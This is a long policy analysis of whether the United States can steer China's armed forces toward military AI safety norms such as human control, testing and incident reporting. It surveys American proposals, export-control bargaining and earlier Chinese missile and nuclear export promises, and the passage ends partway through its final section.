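# Can the United States steer China towards AI safety norms in military systems?

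## What steering China would mean, and how to tell whether it happened

A military AI safety norm is a shared expectation, binding or not, about how armed forces test, limit and supervise AI systems. For several years American officials and analysts have looked for ways to bring China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), closer to such norms, and in November 2026 they seemed to have made progress. After a summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, a Reuters report). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi wants AI to remain "under human control"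 but does not mention weapons or armed forces. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It is therefore unclear what, if anything, the PLA will do differently. It is also unclear whether American influence produced the agreement.

### What armed forces use AI for, and which norms apply

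Four uses matter most here, and they carry quite different dangers.

Target recognition is the most established. Software sorts images and other sensor data into categories such as tank, truck or ambulance. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey et al., 2025) traces its rise to Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find and classify targets in large volumes of surveillance data using neural networks. Such software can fail when the battlefield looks unlike the examples it learned from, so the main proposed norm is testing. States that endorse the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023, accept that they should test military AI rigorously throughout its life and check that safety features have not degraded in systems that keep learning after delivery.

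Decision support goes a step further by combining reports, ranking options and proposing plans to a commander. Ukraine used one such tool, Palantir's MetaConstellation, to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence, and Mishra and colleagues credit it with enabling precise long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission that Chinese military experts have written about a "command brain" that would help plan operations. A person still formally makes the decision in these systems, but may accept the machine's output without checking it, a habit called automation bias. An officer who has forty seconds to choose from a ranked list may add very little judgment. This is why the Political Declaration asks for training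 as well as oversight by senior officials.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In practice autonomy comes in degrees. A person may approve each strike ("in the loop"), watch and be able to stop the weapon ("on the loop"), or have no further part after launch. All three involve a human at some point, which is one reason states can endorse "human control" and mean different things by it. The main American rule, the U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires testing and requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways. The Political Declaration has a similar provision on disengaging or deactivating systems. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive an order to switch off, so it needs a built-in safeguard that detects its own faults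 or stops it when contact ends.

In nuclear warning and command, AI could sift satellite and radar data for signs of a missile launch, or advise leaders on how to respond. Errors are most dangerous here, and leaders have only minutes to catch them. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. The agreement does not cover the warning data behind that decision, so a leader could comply with it and still launch because of a false alarm.

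Incident reporting applies to all four uses. If an uncrewed vessel strays or fires by mistake, the other side cannot tell by watching whether it is a malfunction or an attack, and a quick message could settle the matter. The Political Declaration does not require incident reporting, and it has no clause on nuclear weapons. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the two governments had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He presented it as part of a dialogue on advanced AI in general, so it is unclear whether the channel would cover military incidents.

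### Who decides on Chinese weapons

The PLA answers to the Communist Party rather than the state, through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The commission and the equipment departments under it, rather than the diplomats and economic officials whom Americans usually meet, choose what the PLA buys. Stokes adds that Chinese leaders insist on tight political control, above all over nuclear weapons. Authority below the top leadership shifts. In February 2024 Stokes judged that one service, the Strategic Support Force, held the largest share of the PLA's resources and authority for developing AI, but Beijing dissolved it two months later.

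This matters for any promise made at a summit. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), the Chinese-language account of the Shenzhen meeting, names four officials who sat with Xi. None of the four is a military officer, although the list ends with "and others". Xi could turn a promise into an order, since he holds both posts, but until he does, nobody in the PLA's purchasing offices has a reason to change a specification.

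### Five ways to influence a rival, and one accident

The bluntest way to steer China is to threaten a penalty. Analysts use "leverage" to mean both threats like this and offers of benefits, and for AI the usual instrument is control over advanced chips. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a sceptical piece from the Council on Foreign Relations, calls export controls the biggest single constraint on China's AI development. That may well be true, but denying chips to a rival limits what it can build. It changes how the rival tests or supervises its weapons only if Washington says which change would bring relief and Beijing believes it. The threat also carries little force if China doesn't want the chips. AsiaOne reported Bessent telling reporters that China has placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, while it builds its own chip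 industry.

The United States can also use benefits as leverage. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford forum on the May 2026 summit, describes how the United States eased some chip controls while China suspended its controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026. The forum treats these as steps in a mutual de-escalation. Issue linkage would go further by making such a concession depend on conduct in another field, such as arms. The exchange also shows that Beijing has leverage, so it may ask for concessions in return if the United States makes demands about weapons.

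Technical help works differently, because it need not change anyone's mind. One side hands over a test method or a design for a safety lock, and the other can then do something it already wanted to do. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, favour a modest, non-negotiated exchange of technical practices, with export controls not up for discussion. In military systems, however, a target recogniser that makes fewer mistakes is safer for civilians but also a better weapon, so the most useful help is often what the donor least wants to give.

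A country can also lead by example. It adopts and publishes a rule, and counts on others to copy it because the rule seems sensible or because staying outside looks bad. Much of the thinking behind the Political Declaration is of this kind. Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* describes it as guidelines meant, among other things, to "demonstrate collective leadership". The Pentagon had already adopted five principles for defence AI in 2020, including governability, which calls for ways to deactivate a system. According to Mishra and colleagues, China had not formalised an equivalent as of November 2025, though a paper it presented at the United Nations in 2022 endorsed safety and control in general terms. An example also has to stay in place long enough for others to follow it, and Mishra and colleagues note that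 in 2025 Trump revoked an executive order that had reinforced the five principles. Others also have to understand what the example is. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the Pentagon's definitions need an update because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Chinese officials who wanted to copy the American rule would first have to work out which weapons it covers.

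The fifth way is persuasion among experts. Engineers and officers from the two sides meet, one group convinces the other that some practice is dangerous, and those who are convinced argue the case at home. Unlike technical help, which changes what a rival can do, persuasion changes what it wants. MacCarthy and Schonander urge both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts, and cite a 2024 meeting in Geneva that stalled. CFR gives reasons to expect little from persuasion. Leading PLA strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have blamed Soviet concessions for weakening the Soviet Union. An officer who believes that will see a safety briefing as an attempt to gain an advantage. But the engineers who certify guidance systems may be easier to convince than the strategists who write about arms control.

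The United States also influences China's military unintentionally, because the PLA watches American forces and adapts to them. Stokes describes a PLA concept called "multidomain precision warfare", which treats the networks behind US military power as weak points too and needs AI to find those points quickly enough. American strength shaped that programme more directly than any diplomatic request is likely to. A newer stimulus is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth unveiled in September 2026 to bring US military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). By early December its planners were working to near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Chinese planners might respond by rushing similar systems into service, investing in defences,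 or taking more interest in talks. Steering requires that the United States sought the change, so none of these responses would count, even though American action prompted them. A hurried response could also undo whatever the five deliberate routes had achieved.

### Four checks

When China does something Washington wanted, it is tempting to treat the request as the cause. Four checks guard against that.

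Timing is the first thing to check because it is the easiest. A change that began before the American effort cannot be its result. But dates can mislead, because the PLA may adopt a rule long before outsiders learn of it, and a change that comes a month after American pressure may have been in preparation for years.

There should also be evidence that the American act led to the Chinese decision through one of the five routes. Good evidence would be a Chinese official's account of the decision, a rule that copies American wording, or a concession made on the day a sanction lifts. Without such evidence, a close match in timing can't be distinguished from coincidence.

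The hardest thing to establish is whether China would have acted anyway. Party leaders who insist on political control have their own reasons to distrust weapons that act alone, and other states press for limits too. It helps to check whether China made the same change where Washington had not asked for it, or kept to it after the pressure stopped. For example, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that China itself raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. The two leaders agreed to open an AI dialogue the following May, but because Beijing had brought the subject up, the dialogue may not have been a concession to Washington.

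The last check, depth, concerns what changed rather than why. It works as a ladder.

| Rung | What changes | Where outsiders might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Public words | Speeches, votes, endorsed declarations | Published texts, at once |
| Internal rules | Orders, regulations, training manuals | Military newspapers, leaks, sometimes nowhere |
| Purchases | What the PLA specifies and pays for | Tenders and contracts, where these are public |
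| Conduct in the field | What units do on patrol, in exercises and in crises | Encounters at sea or in the air, accidents |

Evidence gets scarcer towards the bottom of the table, and for AI it does so quickly. Stokes does cite researchers who analysed 343 PLA equipment contracts to learn which kinds of AI the military was buying. But Stokes also observes that software is hard to see in satellite images, and that a drone's lack of a crew is little evidence of how much it decides for itself. So the absence of visible change is weak evidence that nothing changed. Change also need not start with a public statement, because an army can buy a safer system without announcing it, perhaps to avoid seeming to have yielded. The record of each change needs an end date as well as a start date, since a rule that lapses after two years is a smaller achievement than one that lasts for twenty.

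An invented case shows how the checks work together. In March, American diplomats ask China to fit its armed uncrewed patrol boats with a switch that lets an operator on shore stop them. In return they offer export licences for marine engines, which Washington never issues. In June, American naval officers give their Chinese counterparts a ten-page technical note at a meeting. In October, a Chinese spokesperson endorses the idea. The following spring, the PLA Navy issues a tender that requires the switch, in wording that follows the note almost line by line.

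The timing is consistent with American influence. The copied wording suggests that this influence came through technical help rather than the promised benefit, which never arrived. Then a researcher finds a Chinese naval journal from two years earlier, in which an engineer describes a runaway boat and recommends much the same switch, so China was probably already moving towards adopting one. As for depth, the change has reached purchases, but nobody has yet seen an operator stop a boat at sea. A fair verdict would credit the Americans with the design and perhaps with saving a year or two, but not with the decision to adopt it. They would deserve less credit if the next tender dropped the requirement.

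## What Washington has been urged to do

Most American proposals ask China for talks, shared principles, or a broader version of a promise Xi has already made. Few ask for anything as specific as a stop switch on a patrol boat. The proposals differ on what would get Beijing to agree. Some rely on the United States setting a good example or on a common fear of accidents, and others on American strength. Hardly any discuss what China would gain or lose by changing how the PLA tests and supervises its AI.

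### Common standards with allies, then talks with Beijing

In November 2025, soon after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, CNAS analysts Jacob Stokes, Paul Scharre and Josh Wallin set out a plan that relies mostly on example. Their Breaking Defense article, *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, criticizes the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 for dealing mainly with private companies and largely skipping how armed forces should use AI. They want Washington to start by working with its allies Japan, South Korea, Australia and the NATO countries to write common technical standards, agree on how to test military AI, and align their policies on AI weapons. American diplomats would also build on the Political Declaration by sharing what engineers know about making such weapons perform as designed.

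The three ask for narrower steps with China. Trump and Xi would invite other nuclear powers to join the 2024 pledge on human control of nuclear weapons (France and the United Kingdom have already issued similar statements). They would also tell their officials to work out how to implement the pledge and how each side could check that the other complies.

The plan is meant to give Washington an advantage it can use to "pressure Beijing", but it includes no penalty for staying outside the standards. The allied part of the plan would also be hard to extend to China. Allies can agree on detailed standards because they share secrets, while the PLA would see only what they publish. It could easily copy a rule to "test rigorously", but the failure data and pass marks that give the rule meaning would stay inside the alliance.

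Stokes, Scharre and Wallin assume that Beijing wants to take part. They argue that China had little say in the early United Nations or in Cold War arms control, but comes to AI as a power second only to the United States. This is a good reason to expect China to join talks, but a weaker reason to expect it to accept an American draft, since a government that had little say in earlier negotiations may well want to write the draft itself this time.

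Stokes and Daniel Remler took the idea further in May 2026 in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI*. They want experts from both sides to discuss conventional weapons as well, including what should happen when an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target or one country's drone ship collides with the other's. They consider military AI the AI issue on which the two governments can most easily make progress, because both want to avoid unintended escalation. The Shenzhen understanding six months later extended the principle of human involvement beyond nuclear weapons, but without the working-level detail that they regarded as the next step.

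Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) had already listed all of these options: a bilateral dialogue on military AI, a leaders' summit, unofficial talks between experts, and work through allies.

### Stopping an accident from becoming a war

Other proposals start from the crisis both sides want to avoid. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have run unofficial talks on AI and national security. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* offers the participants a model of how an AI-driven crisis unfolds.

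The crisis begins with a technical failure or with a government's decision to use an AI system. The failure may be an error that engineers can identify, an error they cannot identify because the model is opaque, or a signal distorted by natural conditions. The system's action then does damage, and the injured state responds. If the response also relies on AI, a second system may fail and the crisis may escalate.

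The two governments would then have to decide which dangers to tackle first. Risk is usually measured as probability multiplied by seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of such a crisis. The governments could instead count the scenarios they can foresee, or begin with the systems closest to deployment. Sisson finds no basis for trusting one method over the others. Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre, replying in the same publication, would start with mature systems and monitor newer ones.

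Colin Kahl, who headed policy at the Pentagon under Biden, also proposes that the United States and China announce drone-swarm exercises in advance and report the safety lessons afterwards. They would exchange testing principles and descriptions of their procedures, but not code. A person would have to authorise any use of weapons when their forces meet in peacetime, such as when a fighter intercepts an aircraft or one ship shadows another. Neither side would use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command.

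These requests rely on technical exchange and persuasion, and they assume that Beijing fears accidents enough to reveal something about its own systems. Kahl gives two reasons the list contains nothing stronger. An AI hacking tool may sit in both civilian and military networks, and inspectors who got close enough to a drone to examine its software would also learn secrets that could help them defeat it. Kahl therefore looks for "no-regrets" steps, but such steps provide little evidence of whether the PLA has changed.

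Sun asks for more than Kahl does on this point. He writes that in many supposedly supervised systems the human only gives formal approval, and that states should be able to demonstrate that human control is real. If Chinese officers agree, they may be more willing to discuss with American negotiators what counts as control than to let anyone check it.

Several other proposals also address the risk of accidents. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) discusses confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The Center for American Progress proposes an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.

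### Superiority as the best protection

Bill Drexel expects much less from Beijing. In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), he rates the potential for US-China cooperation on norms for AI warfare as "low", below the "medium-low" he gives to catastrophic risks from AI. Stokes and Remler, who also work at CNAS, rank the two the other way around and consider military AI the easiest place to start.

Drexel wants the United States to build a decisive lead in computing power, data, talent and institutions. He argues that if China were nearly equal and still unwilling to cooperate, the two countries would probably race to the bottom on safety. He regards China's poor safety culture as a greater danger than the lack of agreements. He would still expand American efforts to promote norms on military AI and on AI in nuclear command, though he expects little substantive progress with Chinese negotiators.

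A large lead might well protect the United States, but it is less clear how it would make the PLA more careful. Qi Haotian of Peking University describes a different reaction in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the Tsinghua centre. When one side fields a new system, the other feels pressure and spends as much or more to catch up, so both may "win the race but lose security". In Qi's gravest example, AI helps the stronger side find the weaker side's nuclear missiles, and the weaker side may feel it must use them early or lose them.

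Drexel answers that the race is already under way and that no better alternative is feasible. He may be right, but he also notes that America's decisive nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union was very short-lived, which weakens his case. A policy that depends on a lead needs to account for what happens when the lead shrinks.

Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, proposed a "competition floor" in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, written for Townhall during the May 2026 summit. The United States would compete without restraint above that floor and tighten its chip controls, while the two governments would coordinate below it on the weaponisation of powerful AI and on systems that escape control. He asked the summit only for a sentence acknowledging the shared risk and a named official on each side with authority to work on it.

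Beall believes that American pressure makes this possible. The Chinese advisers and laboratory directors he met complained about export controls, limits on remote access to computing, and blacklists of Chinese companies, and then asked to talk about managing risk. Their complaints are decent evidence that the controls hurt, but they don't show that Beijing would change its conduct to escape them, and Beall would tighten the controls whatever it did. Chinese cooperation would therefore have to come from concern about shared danger, and not everyone in Beijing finds the precedents attractive. A Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," when Beall mentioned how the United States and the Soviet Union had built up nuclear cooperation.

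### Who sets the standard

All these plans aim to bring American ideas to China. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) worry about Chinese ideas spreading abroad. In 2025, by Beijing's own count, Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with the two main international standards bodies, many of them related to AI and the internet. Chinese companies have invested in or won contracts for more than $22 billion of digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017. A government that buys a Chinese data centre and takes advice from Chinese consultants may adopt Chinese rules simply because they fit the equipment.

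The two authors want Washington to compete inside international bodies instead of avoiding them. They assume Beijing will fill any gap it finds, but grant that some of its activity may be for show and that counting proposals is a poor way to measure influence.

Wong and Fedasiuk write about civilian AI, and many of the rules they describe have no bearing on weapons. One Chinese standard, for example, enforces censorship by telling developers to sample 4,000 items from a body of training data and reject the source if more than 5 per cent are "illegal and negative". The mechanism could still apply to military AI. An air force that buys Chinese drones also gets Chinese software settings and perhaps Chinese instructors, so it may also adopt Chinese ideas of adequate supervision. Wong and Fedasiuk add that Americans have yet to agree on what they want other countries to do with AI, and that is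 at least as true of military AI.

Chinese scholars reject the premise that one country should bring the other up to standard. In Xiao and colleagues, Qi compares the Pentagon's rules and the Political Declaration with China's papers on military AI and finds them "not fundamentally at odds". If so, neither side has to adopt the other's text, and the natural place to merge them is the United Nations or a forum of the nuclear powers. Sun says the two countries should not form a "G2" that directs everyone else, but that their capabilities give them special responsibilities. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, puts part of the burden on Washington, which she says must stop treating every question about AI as a contest.

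This affects what is on offer as well as status. Sun would widen the nuclear pledge to Britain, France and Russia, much as Stokes, Scharre and Wallin would, and would examine nuclear operations step by step to find where AI adds risk. But he advises against "rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation", roughly the steps that Remler, Stokes and Kahl most want. Qi is more open and can imagine limited sharing of testing practices in the future. Neither speaks for the PLA, but the Tsinghua centre carries out research for Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry, so its papers are a better guide to what Chinese diplomats might accept than to what the armed forces will buy.

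Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) explains that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams agreed to define their terms in parallel glossaries, one American and one Chinese. That was probably wise, since each side could at least learn what the other meant, but it also shows how far they were from a common standard.

The United States and China both declined to join the final declaration of the 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), one of a series of intergovernmental meetings, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. This has weakened Washington's claim to lead, because American diplomats can hardly press China to sign a text that the United States has also declined.

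### The bargain that almost nobody proposes

Very few proposals tie chips, trade or market access to military safety commitments, although exchanging American chips for safer Chinese weapons is an obvious idea. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) identified a "strategy of leverage", which uses AI exports to win concessions, and counted promoters of international safety standards among the strategy's supporters. But the detailed versions deal with companies and with frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems.

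*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) gives the fullest design. Member states would regulate their frontier AI, share its benefits, and deny chips and cloud computing to states that refused to comply. But O'Keefe concedes that it may be harder to persuade states to regulate their own governments' AI than to regulate private companies, and this is the main obstacle to influencing the PLA.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose the most explicit threat. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026), they argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, so Washington must be ready to throttle China to win a mutual one. The deal would slow frontier AI development but would not set rules for weapons. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes giving chipmakers better access to foreign markets if they build in safety features, but it excludes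 China and Russia because they might get around those features.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and other companies could sell high-end chips to China if they gave the US government 25 per cent of the revenue, according to FDD (2025), a think tank that opposed the deal.

Nobody has filled the gap because many supporters of the controls don't want to trade them away. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* calls for a ban on all sales of advanced AI chips to China, arguing that civilian and military uses there cannot be separated. Someone who believes that will not sell chips in return for a promise about military use.

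Other analysts doubt that Washington could gain much by offering China chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to widespread smuggling. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that Beijing expects Washington to cut off supplies at any time, and so will subsidise its own industry even during a pause in the restrictions.

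The difficulty Kahl raised also applies, since an American official licensing chips in return for better-tested PLA drones would need some way to find out how the PLA tests them. None of this rules out a bargain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, still describes American policy as divided between deal-making with China and strict enforcement of the controls.

### Would talks tie only American hands?

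Some opponents object to the talks themselves, arguing that any agreement would restrain the United States more than China. Stokes and Remler report this objection and admit that China's poor record on a 2015 cybersecurity agreement gives it some force. A stronger version of the argument is that a pledge without verification would constrain the United States more because it is more likely to be caught breaking it. The Pentagon publishes its main rule on autonomous weapons, and Congress and the press can expose a breach, while the PLA may never publish its rules. Bessent made a similar argument against slowing down frontier AI in September 2026, as quoted by the Center for American Progress: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

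Stokes and Remler reply that the United States already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can promote that policy without giving up any capability. They add that if China walks out, other countries will see that China was to blame. This argument works well for a promise that repeats existing American rules, but less well if the PLA later fields faster systems and the Pentagon wants to loosen those rules. It also leaves a problem for anyone who hopes to steer China, because if the United States gives up nothing by making the promise, China receives nothing for making the same one and will keep it only if it already wanted to.

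### Disputes that evidence can settle

Much of this disagreement is about how China behaves, and some of the claims can be checked. Beall writes that the first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing because the Biden administration had no leverage. But American chip controls were already in force, and six months later Xi agreed to the nuclear pledge, which Stokes and Remler attribute to a year of grinding diplomacy. Beall may be right that the meeting itself achieved little, but a lack of leverage is a doubtful explanation.

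Older dealings between the two countries bear on other claims.

| Claim in dispute | Who relies on it | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| China drops its promises when pressure eases | Opponents of talks | Promises on missile exports in the 1990s and on commercial hacking in 2015 |
| Control over chips gives lasting leverage | Beall, O'Keefe | China's chip purchases and production since 2022 |
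| A rival will use safety methods that the other side shares | Kahl | Exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories |
| A large American lead prevents a race to the bottom | Drexel | China's nuclear choices while it was far weaker |
| Beijing has its own reasons to fear accidents | Stokes and Remler, Sisson | Chinese military writing and purchases |

Even if every past exchange of safety methods had worked as its supporters hoped, a member of Congress could still refuse to help China build more dependable weapons, and a Chinese general could still reject a sensible rule because Americans wrote it.

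## Promises won under threat of sanctions: missile exports and commercial hacking

Opponents of AI talks with Beijing say that China drops its promises when pressure eases, and much of their evidence comes from two episodes. From 1991 Washington used sanctions to get China to stop supplying missiles to Pakistan and Iran. In 2015 it threatened sanctions to get China to stop stealing American trade secrets by hacking. Beijing made promises in both cases, kept some parts of them and broke others.

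### A missile ten kilometres short of the limit

The missile dispute concerned the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a set of voluntary guidelines from 1987. Participating governments restrict exports of missiles that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. China was not a member, and in 1991 its foreign minister, Qian Qichen, said that China had no obligations under an agreement other countries had reached among themselves.

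Chinese companies were then marketing the M-11, a mobile missile with a published range of 290 kilometres and a payload of 800 kilograms. Chinese officials told the Americans that it fell below the MTCR's limits. But a missile flies further with a lighter warhead, so the Americans held that an M-11 carrying 500 kilograms exceeded the limits. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002), a dissertation that draws on interviews with American and Chinese officials, describes years of similar arguments over what each Chinese pledge covered.

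*China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2015) sets out the official record for the US Congress, including four rounds of US penalties and Chinese promises.

| American penalty | Chinese promise | American relief | Transfers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991: sanctions on two state companies | To abide by the MTCR (November 1991, February 1992) | Waiver, March 1992 | 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan, November 1992 |
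| August 1993: sanctions on the aerospace ministry and its companies | Not to export ground-to-ground missiles that meet the MTCR thresholds (October 1994) | Waiver, November 1994 | Missile parts and technology to Pakistan, Iran and others |
| 2000: sanctions pending, satellite licences on hold | Not to help any country build nuclear-capable missiles, and to publish export controls (November 2000) | Waiver, licensing resumes | Press reports of 12 shipments of parts to Pakistan in early 2001 |
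| September 2001: sanctions on one state company, which also blocked satellite exports to China | Export regulations and a control list (August 2002) | None | Help for Pakistani missile production in 2003; missile-related supplies still reported for 2011 |

In the 1994 statement, China accepted that a missile should be judged by its "inherent" capability rather than its advertised range, which closed the M-11 loophole. The two ministers who signed the statement described it differently on the same afternoon (Christopher and Qian 1994, *The US and China*). Secretary of State Warren Christopher announced a "global and verifiable" ban, while Qian said that China was reaffirming its promise of March 1992, which it had made before delivering the 34 missiles. The joint statement has no clause on inspection or reporting, so it is unclear how Christopher thought the ban could be verified.

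Its explicit ban also applied only to complete missiles. The MTCR has a long annex of parts, materials and production equipment, and the State Department gave inconsistent accounts of whether China had accepted it. A 1996 fact sheet indicated that it had. According to a 2000 Senate report, the department had told Congress that China accepted the guidelines but not the annex. A Chinese company could therefore stop shipping missiles, help Pakistan equip a factory to make them, and claim to be following the rules. Wolfsthal (1994) had already remarked in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* that history was repeating itself.

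In September 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, and China's big delivery to Pakistan followed two months later. According to Medeiros, the sale led the Chinese to form a lasting link between their missile exports and American arms for Taiwan. Kan thinks China had probably planned the delivery before Bush approved the sale. Either way, Chinese officials came to treat restraint on missile exports as something they could withdraw when Washington displeased them.

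### The broadest promise, and what became of it

The pledge of November 2000 went much further. In a statement that appears in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000), China said it had no intention of helping any country "in any way" to develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It promised to publish a control list that would include dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) and to require a licence for everything on it.

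In return the State Department waived the sanctions that American law required for past transfers to Pakistan and Iran. It also resumed processing licences for American satellites to fly on Chinese rockets. Washington had first offered these launches in 1988, hoping that the income would replace what Chinese aerospace companies earned from missiles. Each launch then brought in between $15 million and $30 million. The offer reached a relevant company, since China Great Wall Industry Corporation, which launched the satellites, was one of the two companies that Washington penalised in 1991.

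Within months, both halves of the bargain were in trouble. The *Washington Times* reported that a Chinese company had sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile components in early 2001. In September 2001, the new Bush administration imposed sanctions that again stopped satellite exports, removing China's reward under the bargain. As of October 2003, China had made no commercial satellite launches since 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2003).

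China published its missile export regulations anyway, on 25 August 2002, just before a senior American official arrived to prepare a summit. The control list followed the MTCR closely, but the regulations omitted its strong presumption against exporting complete missiles of the most capable class. Bush left the sanctions in place, so China's most far-reaching formal change brought no relief from them, although a presidential meeting two months later may have been reward enough.

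Washington also found its largest threat too costly to carry out. When it penalised the arms maker NORINCO in 2003, the law extended the import ban beyond that company to Chinese government activity in electronics, space systems and military aircraft. One estimate put the trade at risk at $12 billion. The Bush administration suspended the wider ban for a year, extended the suspension five times and made the suspension permanent in 2007. Kan notes that the administration did not point to any new Chinese cooperation in return.

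Narrower penalties seem to have had more effect. By 2006 sanctioned companies, including NORINCO, were setting up internal compliance programmes and seeking American training in export control. Kan takes this as evidence that the sanctions hurt their business. Even so, in 2011 NORINCO and two other companies tried to sell $200 million of arms to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya despite United Nations sanctions.

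The United States sanctioned the trader Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, or his companies 14 times between 2004 and 2014 over missile supplies to Iran, and eventually offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest. The Chinese police did not arrest Li, although foreign reporters managed to contact him. More recent testimony in the Wisconsin Project's *Hearing on “China’s Nuclear Forces”* still describes entities in China as a source of nuclear and missile items for countries of concern.

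### Reactors in exchange for Iran

Washington did better over nuclear trade, where it could keep withholding a reward. The two countries signed a civil nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but Congress barred American companies from selling reactors under it until the president certified China's record on the spread of nuclear weapons. No president did so for twelve years.

Jiang Zemin wanted his October 1997 visit to Washington to succeed. In the weeks before it, China issued nuclear export regulations, promised to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and joined the Zangger Committee, a group of countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports. At the summit, the two governments signed an agreement of intent on peaceful nuclear technology, according to the Energy Department announcement reproduced by the Acronym Institute. President Bill Clinton signed the certification in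 January 1998.

China's promise on Iran is the clearest American success in either case. As Medeiros points out, it went beyond anything the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required, so China gave up business that no treaty forbade. Most of the reward was also still to come. Robert Einhorn, then a State Department official, told Congress that any breach would put later cooperation at risk, a threat the United States cannot make with a one-off waiver. American industry also wanted the trade, and in 2006 Westinghouse won a Chinese deal after bidding to supply four reactors.

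The promise weakened but did not fail completely. American intelligence agencies at first reported that China appeared to be keeping it, but dropped that remark in a report of February 2001. Two years later the CIA's director, George Tenet, warned that Chinese firms "may be backing away" from it. In 2007 a company in Dalian supplied Iran's nuclear programme with graphite, tungsten and high-strength steel. These sales were serious, but smaller than the civil nuclear projects that Washington had asked China to cancel.

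In Pakistan, China did little more than its commitments literally required. In May 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members may not sell reactors to a country unless all of its declared nuclear sites are open to inspection. Pakistan does not meet that condition. Three weeks before joining, China signed a contract to build a second reactor there, which was exempt because it predated China's membership. Beijing later cited an older agreement to justify two more reactors.

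American officials eventually became dissatisfied with the arrangement. A State Department official said in a speech published by New Paradigms Forum that the Obama administration had promoted the 2015 successor agreement as good for nonproliferation, and that this "didn't turn out to be true".

### How much of the change was American

The timing and wording of China's promises suggest that US pressure helped secure them, and they link promise to benefit unusually clearly. In the 1994 statement, China explicitly made its restraint conditional, promising not to export the missiles once the United States lifted the sanctions. In 2000, China's pledge and the US sanctions waiver came on the same day.

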